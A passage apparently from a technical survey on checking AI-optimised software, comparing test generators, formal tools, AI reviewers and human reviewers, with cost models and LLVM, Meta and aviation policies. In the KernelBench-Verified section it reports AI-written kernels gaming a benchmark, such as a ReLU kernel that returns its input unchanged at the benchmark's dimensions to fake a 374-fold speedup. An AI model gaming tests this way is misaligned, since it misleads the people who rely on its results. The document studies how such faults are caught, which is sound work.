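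Le and colleagues then ran two test generators, DiffTGen and Randoop, which search for inputs on which the patch and the human fix differ. DiffTGen exposed 27 incorrect patches and Randoop 31. They had only seven patches in common, so together they exposed 51 of the 152, about a third. The study used the developers' majority verdict as the standard of correctness, so people's large apparent advantage over the tools doesn't show that they judge patches better.

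The researchers who had originally labelled the patches agreed with the majority of developers on 89% of them. The two groups disagreed outright on 12 patches, 10 of which the researchers had called correct and the developers incorrect. Some of the researchers had built the tools whose patches they were judging, which may have made them lenient.

A larger study, *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019), got much better results for tools. It ran about 4.5 million generated tests on 638 patches and caught 274 of the 381 that people had called incorrect, or 72%. Part of the improvement came from comparing errors as well as returned values, so that a patch failed if it crashed where the human fix did not.

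The 72% measures how far the tests could replace people on these patches, but not how much they add after human review. Of the 257 patches that researchers had judged correct, the tests exposed 10 as wrong and raised false alarms on 6 others. Ten looks small beside 274, but experts had missed these mistakes, and the tests produced an input that demonstrated each one.

Unaided judgement of a patch can be unstable. One research group called a patch to a charting program correct, another called it incorrect, and a third could not decide. The developers recruited by Le and colleagues called it incorrect. When two of the original groups were contacted for the larger study, both concluded that it was correct after all.

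These studies are old, and the developers in the first averaged only 3.5 years of experience. Still, the task resembles checking an optimisation, because in both cases the reviewer has a trusted program to compare with. Test generators should therefore be at least as useful for checking optimised software as they were for checking repairs.

### Which tasks suit people and which suit tools

People and tools are good at different parts of checking an optimised program. The table combines the results above with those on tests, proofs and reading.

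| Task | Who does it better | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: is the required behaviour what users want? | People, though they make many mistakes | A proof checker cannot judge this, but people in one experiment judged only 45% of specifications correctly. |
| Worth: does the gain justify the change? | People, if they have measurements | A maintainer saw that postponed work would save nothing. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejections that Qi and colleagues read. |
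| Context: does the change fit the rest of the program? | People who know the program | A maintainer recognised that a new cache duplicated an existing one. A Google reviewer missed an assertion further down the same code. |
| Maintainability: can others understand and change the code? | People, with much disagreement | METR's maintainers refused changes that passed the tests because of their quality, but also refused 32% of fixes that projects had already accepted. |
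| Rare inputs: does the candidate fail on unusual data? | Tools | Generated tests found undeclared changes in 14 of 30 merged fixes, and exposed 10 patches that researchers had judged correct. |
| Arithmetic: are the numbers right in every case? | Tools | A solver can check a ten-digit constant for all 32-bit numbers. Reviewers merged the inaccurate covariance formula. |
| Memory safety: does the program stay within its own memory? | Tools, within the limits of their model | Alive2 found reads that the original loop never made and that tests had missed. Claude proved 239 test programs free of memory errors. |
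| Speed: is the candidate faster? | Tools, on a workload that people choose | Careful timing found no significant gain in 9 of 30 merged fixes. A Google reviewer's suggestion raised processor use. |

The evidence is uneven. Only the repair studies had people and tools judge the same candidates, and they support the row on rare inputs. The rows on arithmetic and memory safety rest on what solvers and proofs can establish and on a few faults that people missed, not on comparisons with expert readers. The evidence on worth and context consists only of individual cases that researchers chose because they were instructive, so nobody knows how often a maintainer's knowledge prevents a useless change.

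The four tasks that suit people depend on facts outside the two programs being compared, such as what users want or what the next programmer will find readable. Tools are better at working out what the programs compute and how long they take, but they can still go wrong without a fact they need. Some of the six false alarms in the repair study arose because the test generators had no information about which inputs a function was supposed to receive, so they tried inputs that no caller would send.

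Writing such a fact into the code can move part of a task from people to tools. If an engineer knows that no stored count is ever 0 and asserts this in the code, a test or a solver can check the map change that depends on it. When a Google reviewer refused v.reserve(2), the code already contained such an assertion, and a tool that compared the two numbers would have found that they matched.

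## What AI reviewers add

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a change and reports problems or gives a verdict. Like a person, and unlike a solver, it can use names, comments and the author's description to work out what code is for. It also costs little to run and reads the hundredth change as carefully as the first. But its approval, unlike a proof, does not guarantee that the original and optimised programs behave the same on every input.

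Some optimisers already include an AI reviewer. ECO's model, for example, checks its own edits before an engineer sees them. A separate AI reviewer is worth adding if it finds enough faults that tests and people miss to justify the time people spend on its false alarms.

### A reviewer that has to demonstrate the fault

Ni and Li (2026), in *Archer*, describe an AI reviewer of that name for changes to LLVM's optimisations. These changes alter the optimiser itself, so one wrong rule can damage any program that LLVM compiles afterwards. Archer works in three stages:

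1. It learns from past faults. Ni and Li collected 317 corrections to LLVM, dating back to 2017. For each one, a language model drafts an obligation, a rule that the transformation should have respected. A second model writes a small program and a transformed version that breaks the rule. If Alive2 finds no difference between the two, Archer discards the obligation. The 188 cases that survived cover 45 transformations, and a third model condenses them into a short guide to each.
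2. It analyses the new change. An agent reads the changed code with the guide for that transformation, and it can search LLVM's source code and language reference. It writes down specific suspicions, each with a way to alter a test program, a reason why the change might mishandle the result, and what should go wrong.
3. It tries to demonstrate the fault. Archer alters the tests that came with the change to match each suspicion, compiles them, and checks the output with Alive2. It can also run the program before and after optimisation in an interpreter that detects undefined behaviour, which helps when Alive2 cannot decide. Archer reports a fault only if it appears with the changed compiler and not with the old one.

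One fault it found was in a change that moves work out of loops:

```
i + x == 1     // before: one addition on every pass
i == 1 - x     // after: 1 - x needs computing only once
```

The two comparisons always give the same answer, even when the numbers wrap round. However, the change left in place an LLVM flag called samesign, which makes the program's behaviour undefined if the two sides of the comparison have different signs, with 0 counting as non-negative. When x is 1 and i is −1, the original compares 0 with 1, which have the same sign, but the new version compares −1 with 0, which do not. Alive2 wrongly passed the loop, and running both versions with these values exposed the fault.

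Ni and Li ran Archer on 398 changes submitted to LLVM in the two months to 28 February 2026. It reported 51 faults, of which 34 made LLVM silently produce wrong programs and 17 crashed the compiler.

| Developers' response | 70 open changes | 328 closed changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7 | 26 | 33 |
| Confirmed, fix postponed | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Not yet confirmed | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Not accepted | 0 | 3 | 3 |
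| All reports | 15 | 36 | 51 |

Reviewing each change took about 15 minutes and cost about $2.50, or roughly $22 for each fault that developers fixed or confirmed. Two of the three reports they did not accept concerned a feature that LLVM is retiring. In the third, Archer had misread a rule about nondeterministic behaviour.

LLVM's reviewers may not have missed all 36 faults found in the closed changes. GitHub closes a change whether a project merges or rejects it, and Ni and Li do not report how many of the 328 changes LLVM merged. But developers would have little reason to repair a rejected change, so most of the 26 fixed faults had probably entered the compiler.

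### Why general review tools missed known faults

Ni and Li also tested Archer on 47 older changes that had each made LLVM produce wrong code. They found these changes by tracing bug reports back through LLVM's history, so all 47 had got past whatever review and tests LLVM applied at the time.

Four commercial tools (Codex, GitHub Copilot, CodeRabbit and Greptile) did poorly when reviewing code with a known fault. Most of their review comments were about things like style, incomplete code comments or missing parameters, and most of the problems they raised were false alarms or unrelated to the known fault. They rarely supplied a program that demonstrated a problem, so someone had to investigate each review comment by hand.

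The faults are hard to find by reading because they depend on rules that do not appear near the changed lines. For example, the comparison i == 1 − x gives no sign that a flag has become false. A reviewer has to know that such flags have caused trouble before, or try the right numbers. When Ni and Li removed the obligations, the number of faults Archer found fell by nearly half with each of the three models they tried. DeepSeek-V3.2 found no faults when they just asked it to review the changes, and one when it worked as an ordinary coding agent. A fuzzer designed for LLVM found three, but could not start on 23 of the changes.

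The comparison favours Archer because its developers built it for LLVM and ran the commercial tools with their default settings. The results are stronger evidence that the obligations and checking tools help than that the underlying models differ. Archer still misses many of the 47 faults. Its guard makes the faults it reports more trustworthy, but does not help with changes where it reports no fault.

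### What two AI judges found after hidden tests

An AI reviewer can also look for faults that remain after stricter testing. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added hidden tests to KernelBench, whose usual inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. The hidden tests multiply those inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1.

The negative inputs exposed a faulty kernel that GPT-5.5 had written for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones alone. When the input had the benchmark's exact dimensions, the kernel returned it unchanged, for an apparent speedup of 374 times. For other dimensions it actually computed ReLU, so varying only the dimensions would not have caught the fault.

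On 35 of the 250 tasks, at least one of seven models produced a kernel that passed the usual test but failed a hidden one. The hidden tests alone reduced GPT-5.5's average speedup on single operations from 1.37 to 1.17 times. Across all tasks, its average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times, mostly because the researchers also let the original program use the processor's fast matrix units.

Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, then read 453 kernels that had passed the hidden tests and were still faster than the original. With each kernel, the judges saw the original program and the kernel's measured speedup.

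| Judges that flagged the kernel | Kernels | Assessment by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 4 genuine hacks, 2 legitimate optimisations |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 only | 8 | Incorrect algebra, with errors too small for the tests to catch |
| GPT-5.5 only | 34 | Mostly differences on NaNs and other edge cases |
| Neither | 405 | Legitimate |

The two legitimate kernels had loops that ran at most 64 or 128 times, which was enough for the dimensions in the task. The judges' instructions told them to require correctness beyond those dimensions, so they were applying a stricter condition than the benchmark did. The other four kernels did the following:

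- One matched a list of targets to the rows of a table instead of its columns, then averaged a score over the table. The score is 1 minus the prediction times the target, or 0 if that is negative. For targets 1 and −1 and a table with rows 0, 0 and 1, 1, the correct average is 1 and the kernel's is 1.5. With a billion random entries, the two averages are almost equal.
- One computed running products and stopped as soon as the product reached 0, having already filled the rest of the output with zeros.
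- One divided by √32 instead of measuring the length of a vector made of 32 parts. This works if every part has length 1, but if one part is empty the correct divisor is √31.
- One started a neural network's internal values at zero where the original chose them at random. After 512 steps, the starting values hardly affected the output.

The running-product kernel shows why a verdict needs checking even when both judges agree. Zhang and colleagues count it as a hack, but it stops multiplying only when the product reaches 0, so its output is right for all ordinary numbers. It is wrong only if a NaN or an infinity comes after that point, which is the reason GPT-5.5 gave. Claude Sonnet wrongly claimed that the kernel would also fail on numbers of 1 or more. Requiring Claude to supply a failing input, as Archer must, would have exposed the mistake.

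Requiring both judges to agree suits an audit for deliberate cheating, but is less suitable for deciding what to deploy. It would let through the eight kernels with incorrect algebra and the kernels that mishandle NaNs, which may matter to users. Zhang and colleagues report no separate check of the 405 kernels that neither judge flagged, so the audit cannot show how many faults both missed.

An AI judge's verdict is not a proof, even when the judge is combined with a formal tool. T-LLM, for example, pairs a language-model judge with CBMC, a model checker that examines a program's behaviour up to a fixed number of loop passes. Ye and colleagues cite a false-acceptance rate of 33.8% for T-LLM.

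AI judges can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automated verifiers, finds that they tend to accept too much. On one set of mathematics problems, a language model produced 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a tendency to reject too much, called overcorrection, in models that judge whether code meets its requirements without running tests. It links such biases to prompts that ask for explanations and fixes. A team therefore has to measure both kinds of error with the prompt it intends to use.

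### Faults that people had let through

Ordinary code review offers better evidence of what an AI adds to a human reader. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced 1,000 bugs in 98 open-source projects back to the changes that introduced them. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and people had found the other half only later. The researchers gave each change to AI reviewers without mentioning a bug, and counted a success if one of a reviewer's top five comments identified the bug.

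The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those found after merging. The second figure roughly measures what AI review would add, since these bugs had already got past the project's own process. But it covers only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, and neither figure counts false alarms.

The AI reviewers did worse, by up to 25.5%, on 800 further changes from a large company's private code. More of the bugs there depended on knowledge from outside the changed lines. The private code also could not have been in the models' training data, whereas later fixes to the public projects may have been. Some reviewers relied on a misleading comment or description, which is a particular risk when the AI that wrote a candidate also wrote its explanation. Even Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns.

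These figures may soon be out of date, because the best reviewer's overall success rate rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months. Prompting reviewers to explore the code more improved results by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more, while using several agents improved results by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much.

Better models still need facts that the code does not contain. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested models on planted bugs that broke rules specific to a field. One program scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both the flying hours and the number of flights had reached their limits, although either should have been enough. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much the code revealed about the rule. The same was true even of a panel of four models from three families. Each experiment used only five functions.

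Comparing optimised software with the original program removes much of a reviewer's need for subject knowledge. If the original has "or" where the candidate has "and", a reviewer can see the difference without knowing anything about aircraft. But neither an AI reviewer nor a person can learn from the comparison whether a file will always be in alphabetical order.

AI review also finds faults that weak tests miss. In *More with Less* (2026), a language model reviewed 999 AI-translated scientific programs after a simpler check had compiled them, run them and looked at their output. The model flagged 117 programs as wrongly passed by the simpler check. The most common problems were placeholders instead of real code (31 programs), numerical errors (28) and skipped verification (25). Some of the 117 may be false alarms, because they are the model's own verdicts. Translating a program is also a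 different task from optimising it.

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) shows more clearly how the two kinds of check complement each other, although it covers mathematical descriptions of planning problems rather than optimised programs. A set of tests that could back up every rejection caught 47.7% of planted faults and raised no false alarms. An AI judge that decided by a majority of five votes caught 93.2%, but also rejected 11.7% of the correct descriptions. Both caught 62 of the faults, the judge alone caught 43, and the tests alone caught one. They added almost no coverage, but engineers could act on the tests' rejections without investigating them first.

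### People working with AI reviewers

An AI reviewer that finds more bugs does not necessarily make the person using it better at finding them. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, developers who saw a model's review found no more serious issues than developers who worked unaided. They had plenty of room to improve, since they found every planted issue in only 12 of the 48 reviews done without a list of those issues. The experiment dates from 2024, and a stronger model would give developers a better review to work from. The experiment also doesn't show whether a person adds anything to the best current AI reviewers.

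Results in real projects are also mixed. Yang and colleagues summarise an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. Maintainers may ignore a bot's good suggestion, so the adoption rate does not measure how often the AI was right. The adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity.

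*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, where human reviewers were shifting their attention towards design and intent. Those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the number of changes. Perhaps people with the longest queues were the most likely to use it, but the result is no evidence that AI review alone relieves the shortage of reviewers.

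### The argument for dropping human reading

Some programmers have already stopped reading code. In *Human PR Review Is Next* (Martin, 2026), Martin, a software developer, adopts the rule "I will not read a line of this code". Different AI models review each change, automatic rules check for known kinds of mistake, and agents write tests and fix what the reviewers find. Martin still writes the requirements and tries out the finished program as a user would. StrongDM, a security infrastructure company, goes further, and its rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) include "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

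Martin argues that people never caught every bug, that another AI review costs very little, and that an AI can fix a bug as quickly as it introduced it. Dropping human code review on these grounds is safe only if AI reviewers catch what people would have caught, if they make different mistakes from the AI that wrote the code, and if teams can undo the bugs that reach production.

Claude Opus 5 missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had found in the open-source projects, and it did worse on private code. But the human reviewers had missed half of the bugs in the open-source projects, and the AI found most of those. A team that replaced its human reviewers with Claude Opus 5 might therefore catch more bugs overall but miss some that people would have found. The evidence supports adding an AI reviewer more strongly than it supports replacing human reviewers.

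It is less certain whether AI reviewers make different mistakes from AI authors. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports a trial in which one engineer ran four AI review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places the tools flagged, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool. This shows that the tools comment on different things, but not that they miss different faults, because the count includes comments of every kind and leaves out faults that no tool mentioned. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the errors of nine leading AI judges overlap so much that together the judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

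Using a different model as the reviewer may still help. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) had one company's model review another's work and found substantial problems in 8 of 20 cases, although the sample is too small to give a reliable rate. The paper also reports that its system could count a review as successful when the reviewer had received only part of the material. A model can sometimes catch its own faults too. In *KernelBench-Verified*, each judge flagged one hack that it had written itself.

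The assumption that teams can undo faults is the weakest part of the argument. Monitoring can detect a crash or a slowdown within minutes, and restoring the original program usually fixes it. Wrong results can last much longer. If the faulty weather-station candidate runs for a week, restoring the original program does not remove the false zeros from its records, and later readings above zero will not replace them. Someone has to rebuild the records from the raw readings, if those still exist. Restoring the program also cannot make a cryptographic key secret again after it has leaked through timing.

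The figures on production faults conflict. Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics. As their teams used AI more, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. Chen and Stratton, however, found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Neither result shows how many faults a team could reverse, or how much damage those faults did first.

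Osmani thinks how much code people read should depend on how much damage a fault could do. A programmer working alone on software with no users can reasonably leave nearly all review to AI, while a team with many users should have a person review the parts that could hurt someone. Martin applies the no-reading rule only to personal work and admits that teams who follow it lose a way to learn their own code. StrongDM applies its rule to software that protects other organisations, where a fault is much harder to undo. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that this approach overturns the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not ready for it.

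## How to combine the checks and decide what a person reads

Most teams will read some optimised programs but not all, so they have to choose which ones a person reads. The choice depends on how many faults a reader would find in programs that the other checks have accepted, which depends on whether people and tools miss the same faults.

### Independent errors

Two checks have independent errors if knowing that one has missed a fault gives no information about whether the other will miss it too. For tests and a reviewer, this means:

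P(reviewer misses a fault | tests missed it) = P(reviewer misses a fault)

The chance that both miss a fault is then the product of their separate chances. Take again 100 faulty candidates, of which the tests miss 20. Two reviewers would each catch 60 of the 100 if they read them all, but not the same 60:

| Reviewer | Caught among the 80 that tests reject | Caught among the 20 that tests miss | Faults left after both checks |
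|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the tests | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| Errors shared with the tests | 56 | 4 | 16 |

Both reviewers would get the same score in a trial on all 100 candidates. To tell them apart, a team has to try them on faults that the tests miss. It can collect some by planting faults in a program and keeping those that the tests don't catch.

Two checks can make related errors even if neither copies the other, because some faults are harder for every check to catch. Suppose half of all faults are easy, so that each check misses 10% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 90%. Each check then misses 50% of faults overall. If their errors were independent, both checks would miss the same 25% of faults, but in this example they both miss (0.1² + 0.9²)/2, or 41%. A second check of the same kind therefore catches far fewer additional faults than its overall miss rate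 suggests.

### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers once hoped that separate teams writing the same program would make independent errors. In N-version programming, all the teams' versions run side by side and the system uses the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their results with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

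Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Using programmers from two universities did not help, since a preliminary analysis found every shared fault at both. One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0° or 180°, but some programmers checked for only one of these angles.

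About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest, among other explanations, that compilers and tests tend to catch unusual mistakes and miss those that come from common misconceptions. If so, the faults that reach a reviewer come from the misconceptions the reviewer is most likely to share.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those programs made no mistakes on the million inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected.

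The most common mistake was to measure the wrong circle. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many measured the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), that circle has a radius of 2.5, but a circle of radius 2 centred on (2, 0) contains them all. Programs written by different agents in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

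Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419 times, because two sound programs outvote a bad one. But when two of the three make the same mistake, the majority answer is wrong.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested twelve models, some quite old, on 224 programming problems. On average, 65.9% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, rising to 71.8% on edge cases. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only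 24% of the expected gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

Models' errors do not necessarily become more independent as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of multiple-choice answers and other judgements, found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

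These experiments measure what models write or answer, not which faults they miss in a review. They are still relevant because a reviewer who shares the author's misunderstanding won't see the resulting fault. An AI reviewer that confuses the two circles would probably approve a program that does the same. It therefore makes sense to use a different model as reviewer, and more sense to add a different kind of check. Differential testing against a sound original can expose the wrong circle even if the author and reviewer make the same mistake. Formal checks can share errors too, for example if two proofs rely on the same wrong model of the processor.

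Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, tests cannot justify assuming that failures are independent. If the acceptable rate is one joint failure in a billion runs, a million tests without one are very weak evidence that the true rate is that low.

### The order of the checks

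If a candidate must pass every check and no check affects another, their order changes the total cost but not which candidates get through. Suppose tests cost $0.10 per candidate and reject 30%, while a reader costs $50 per candidate and rejects 40%. For 1,000 candidates, running the tests first costs $100 for the tests and $35,000 for 700 readings, or $35,100 in total. Starting with the reader costs $50,000 before any test has run. An AI reviewer that costs $2.50 per change, as Archer did, belongs between the tests and the reader. If it correctly rejects 20% of the 700 candidates that pass the tests, it costs $1,750 and saves $7,000 of reading.

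*What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) lists running automated checks before human review among the practices that research has long supported. But a reader who sees "tests passed" may read less carefully, a form of automation bias. For example, if tests miss 20 faults and a reader would normally catch half of them, 10 remain. If the label lowers the reader's catch rate to 35%, 13 remain.

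Hiding the test results would waste the reader's time on matters the tests have settled. A more useful label would describe what the tests covered, such as "lists of up to 1,000 names, all in alphabetical order". Someone reviewing the binary search that works only on sorted lists would then know to ask about unsorted ones. A team could also have people note their own concerns before they open an AI reviewer's comments, since a list of comments tends to draw attention away from the rest of the code. Both suggestions are extrapolated from experiments on ordinary code review, but a team can test them by planting faults for reviewers to find.

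### A rule for sending a change to a person

Reading a change is worthwhile, as far as catching faults goes, if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × q × L > c

For a candidate that has passed the other checks, p is the chance that it is still faulty, q is the chance that the reader notices the fault, L is the loss if the fault reaches users, and c is the cost of reading. The product pqL is the average saving per reading.

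The following figures are invented to show how the rule works. A pure function always returns the same result for the same input and has no other effects, such as writing to a file. Authentication code checks that users are who they claim to be.

| | Proved change to a pure function | Unproved change to authentication code |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of a remaining fault | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
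| q, chance that the reader notices | 5% | 30% |
| L, loss from a fault | $100,000 | $5 million |
| c, cost of reading | $50 | $200 |
| p × q × L | $0.50 | $15,000 |

For the pure function, p is low because the proof covers every input, and q is low because any remaining fault is probably in the trusted base, where someone reading the function would not look. The expected saving from reading the function is a hundredth of the cost, so p would have to be more than 100 times higher to justify it. If an agent makes 500 such changes using one theorem template, a person should still read the template, since a mistake there could affect all 500.

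By this rule, the authentication code is well worth reading. If q were only 3%, the saving would still be $1,500. If the estimate of p were also ten times too high, the saving would fall to $150, which is less than the cost of reading.

The change is still risky after someone reads it, because the reader misses 70% of faults. That leaves an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.7 × $5 million, or $35,000. If the faster code will save $2,000 over its lifetime, the team should keep the original and not spend $200 on reading the candidate. The team has this option, unlike with an urgent repair, because a working program already exists. When pL is large and q is small, using a stronger check or rejecting the change helps more than adding another reader.

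The cost c is the easiest input to estimate, since a company knows what an hour of an engineer's time costs. The loss L is harder because a few rare disasters may account for most of it. Past incidents help estimate p, but only for faults that somebody noticed. Meta (2025) describes the Diff Risk Score, in which a language model predicts how likely a code change is to cause a production incident. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If one change in 1,000 causes an incident on average, the incident rate would be 6 in 1,000 among flagged changes and about 0.4 in 1,000 among the rest.

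The hardest input to measure is q, because ordinary records don't show how many faults a reviewer missed. A team can measure it only with known faults that have passed the earlier checks and resemble those its optimiser produces.

The rule also leaves out two effects of reading. A reader may reject a good candidate, which loses the speedup. A reader also learns the code, which is useful even if the code has no faults, so a team that expects to maintain the new code by hand should read some changes that fail the inequality.

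### How LLVM, Meta and aviation divide the work

Few organisations write down such a calculation, but their rules reflect similar choices. At Google, for instance, the engineers who own the code decide on every ECO change that passes the automated checks. LLVM, Meta and the aviation industry have more detailed rules about which decisions can be left to tools.

#### LLVM

LLVM (2024) asks contributors to its instcombine transformation to include at least one Alive2 proof in a pull request. The contributor writes the code before and after the change as two small functions, and Alive2 checks the second against the first. LLVM also asks for tests of awkward cases, such as 13-bit numbers. The person who proposes the optimisation therefore has to supply the evidence for it, and maintainers no longer have to work out the arithmetic themselves.

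The proof covers the example the contributor wrote down, while the compiler contains a general rule written in C++. If that rule also applies where the example's conditions do not hold, the proof will not reveal this. Someone still has to compare the rule with the example, and the faults Archer found show that this comparison can go wrong.

LLVM's separate policy on AI tools is about reviewers' time and responsibility. According to LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions (#154441)*, the project adopted it after a rise in low-quality AI-assisted contributions during 2025. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read everything it produces before asking anyone to review it, label substantial AI content, and be able to answer questions about it. The contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable". The policy bans agents that act in the project's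 online spaces without human approval, and AI reviewers that post comments nobody has checked. The only exception is a bot that maintains some build files.

Under the policy's "golden rule", a change should be worth more to the project than the effort maintainers spend reviewing it. This resembles the inequality, but it weighs that effort against the value of the change rather than the faults a reader might catch. LLVM describes an Alive2 proof as a strong signal of value and correctness, so a proof can justify giving a change some of a maintainer's attention, but it does not replace that attention.

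#### Meta

Meta deploys some changes that no person has read. Adams and colleagues report that over a year the number of significant lines in each change that people submitted and merged rose by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

Meta's response was RADAR, a system that reviews low-risk changes automatically. An AI-written change typically passes through these stages:

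1. RADAR checks where the change came from. Many come from runbooks, which are standing instructions to an agent for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely rejected or reverted them.
2. Fixed rules exclude some kinds of code, including open-source code and code subject to financial-reporting law.
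3. The Diff Risk Score must put the change in the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the runbook has a strong record.
4. An AI reviewer sorts every edit into safe or risky categories. It must find no risk and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
5. The change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it, and then RADAR merges it.

A change that fails any stage goes to a human reviewer. Transformations that follow fixed rules and involve no language model can skip the AI review, because engineers have approved the transformation itself. In the same way, a compiler's rule is checked once, while an agent's rewrites are checked one by one. For changes written by people, the default limit is the safest 5%.

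RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These figures show that Meta can run the system at scale without obvious harm, but not that RADAR reviews better than people, since it selects changes that were already unlikely to cause incidents. Both rates are also calculated over all reviewed changes, including those that RADAR didn't merge. If only merged changes can cause harm, the true rates could be up to 1.6 times higher, which would still be low.

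Adams and colleagues report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. Houck takes the figure to mean that changes closed 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. When Meta relaxed the limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, the approval rate reached 60.31%, but Adams and colleagues give no earlier rate for comparison. They also warn that people may learn less about the code as automatic review expands.

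The evidence is stronger on where to spend the time this saves. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues report a randomised trial at Meta on 15,794 changes in the riskiest 5%. Half received the usual review. For the other half, the system assigned an extra reviewer and warned the author if they tried to merge without approval from that reviewer or another suitable expert. Authors could override the warning by giving a reason.

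With the extra reviewer, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.56% more changes ended below the high-risk threshold. Reviewers wrote 6% more comments, and the time from submission to completion rose by only 0.45%. Because Meta assigned the changes at random, the new procedure very probably caused these differences. But the trial did not count faults, so a lower risk score may mean that authors made the code safer, or only that they made it more like code the model scores as low-risk.

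Together, the two systems move people's attention from changes with a low p to changes with a high p. Neither estimates q, so Meta can't tell from these studies how many of the faults in risky changes its extra reviewers notice.

#### Aviation

Aviation has the strictest rule about optimised code. Regulators use DO-178C guidance to approve aircraft software, and its most demanding category, Level A, covers software whose failure could be catastrophic. Engineers must show which parts of a program their tests have run, and they may do this on the source code. But at Level A, according to guidance quoted by Rapita Systems, if a compiler or other tool adds code that is not directly traceable to the source, engineers must also verify that code.

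LDRA's *object code verification* gives the example of an array-bound check. The source line a[i] = 0 contains no branch, so a single test covers it. The compiler may add instructions that check whether i is within the array and jump to an error routine if it isn't. Full coverage of the source is then no evidence that the jump works. The branch that Clang added to ML-KEM was also absent from the source, although DO-178C addresses correct behaviour, not leaked keys.

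CAST-12, a position paper by aviation regulators, proposes identifying the untraceable code and verifying it. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* identifies such code for one version of AdaCore's own compiler. Such a study is useful only while the compiler and its settings stay the same. Optimisation makes the work harder, because merged or reordered instructions may no longer correspond to any one line of source code. The rule allows optimisation but requires verification of any untraceable code it produces.

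| | Left to tools | Left to people | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Alive2 checks the contributor's example | The contributor reads all AI output; maintainers judge whether the change is worth having | The contributor, by name |
| Meta's RADAR | Risk scoring, AI review and merging of low-risk changes | Risky changes, and approval of the sources that may use RADAR | The author of a human-written change; for bots, RADAR relies on approved sources |
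| DO-178C, Level A | Measuring which code the tests run | Tracing compiled code to its source and justifying what does not match | The company that applies for approval |

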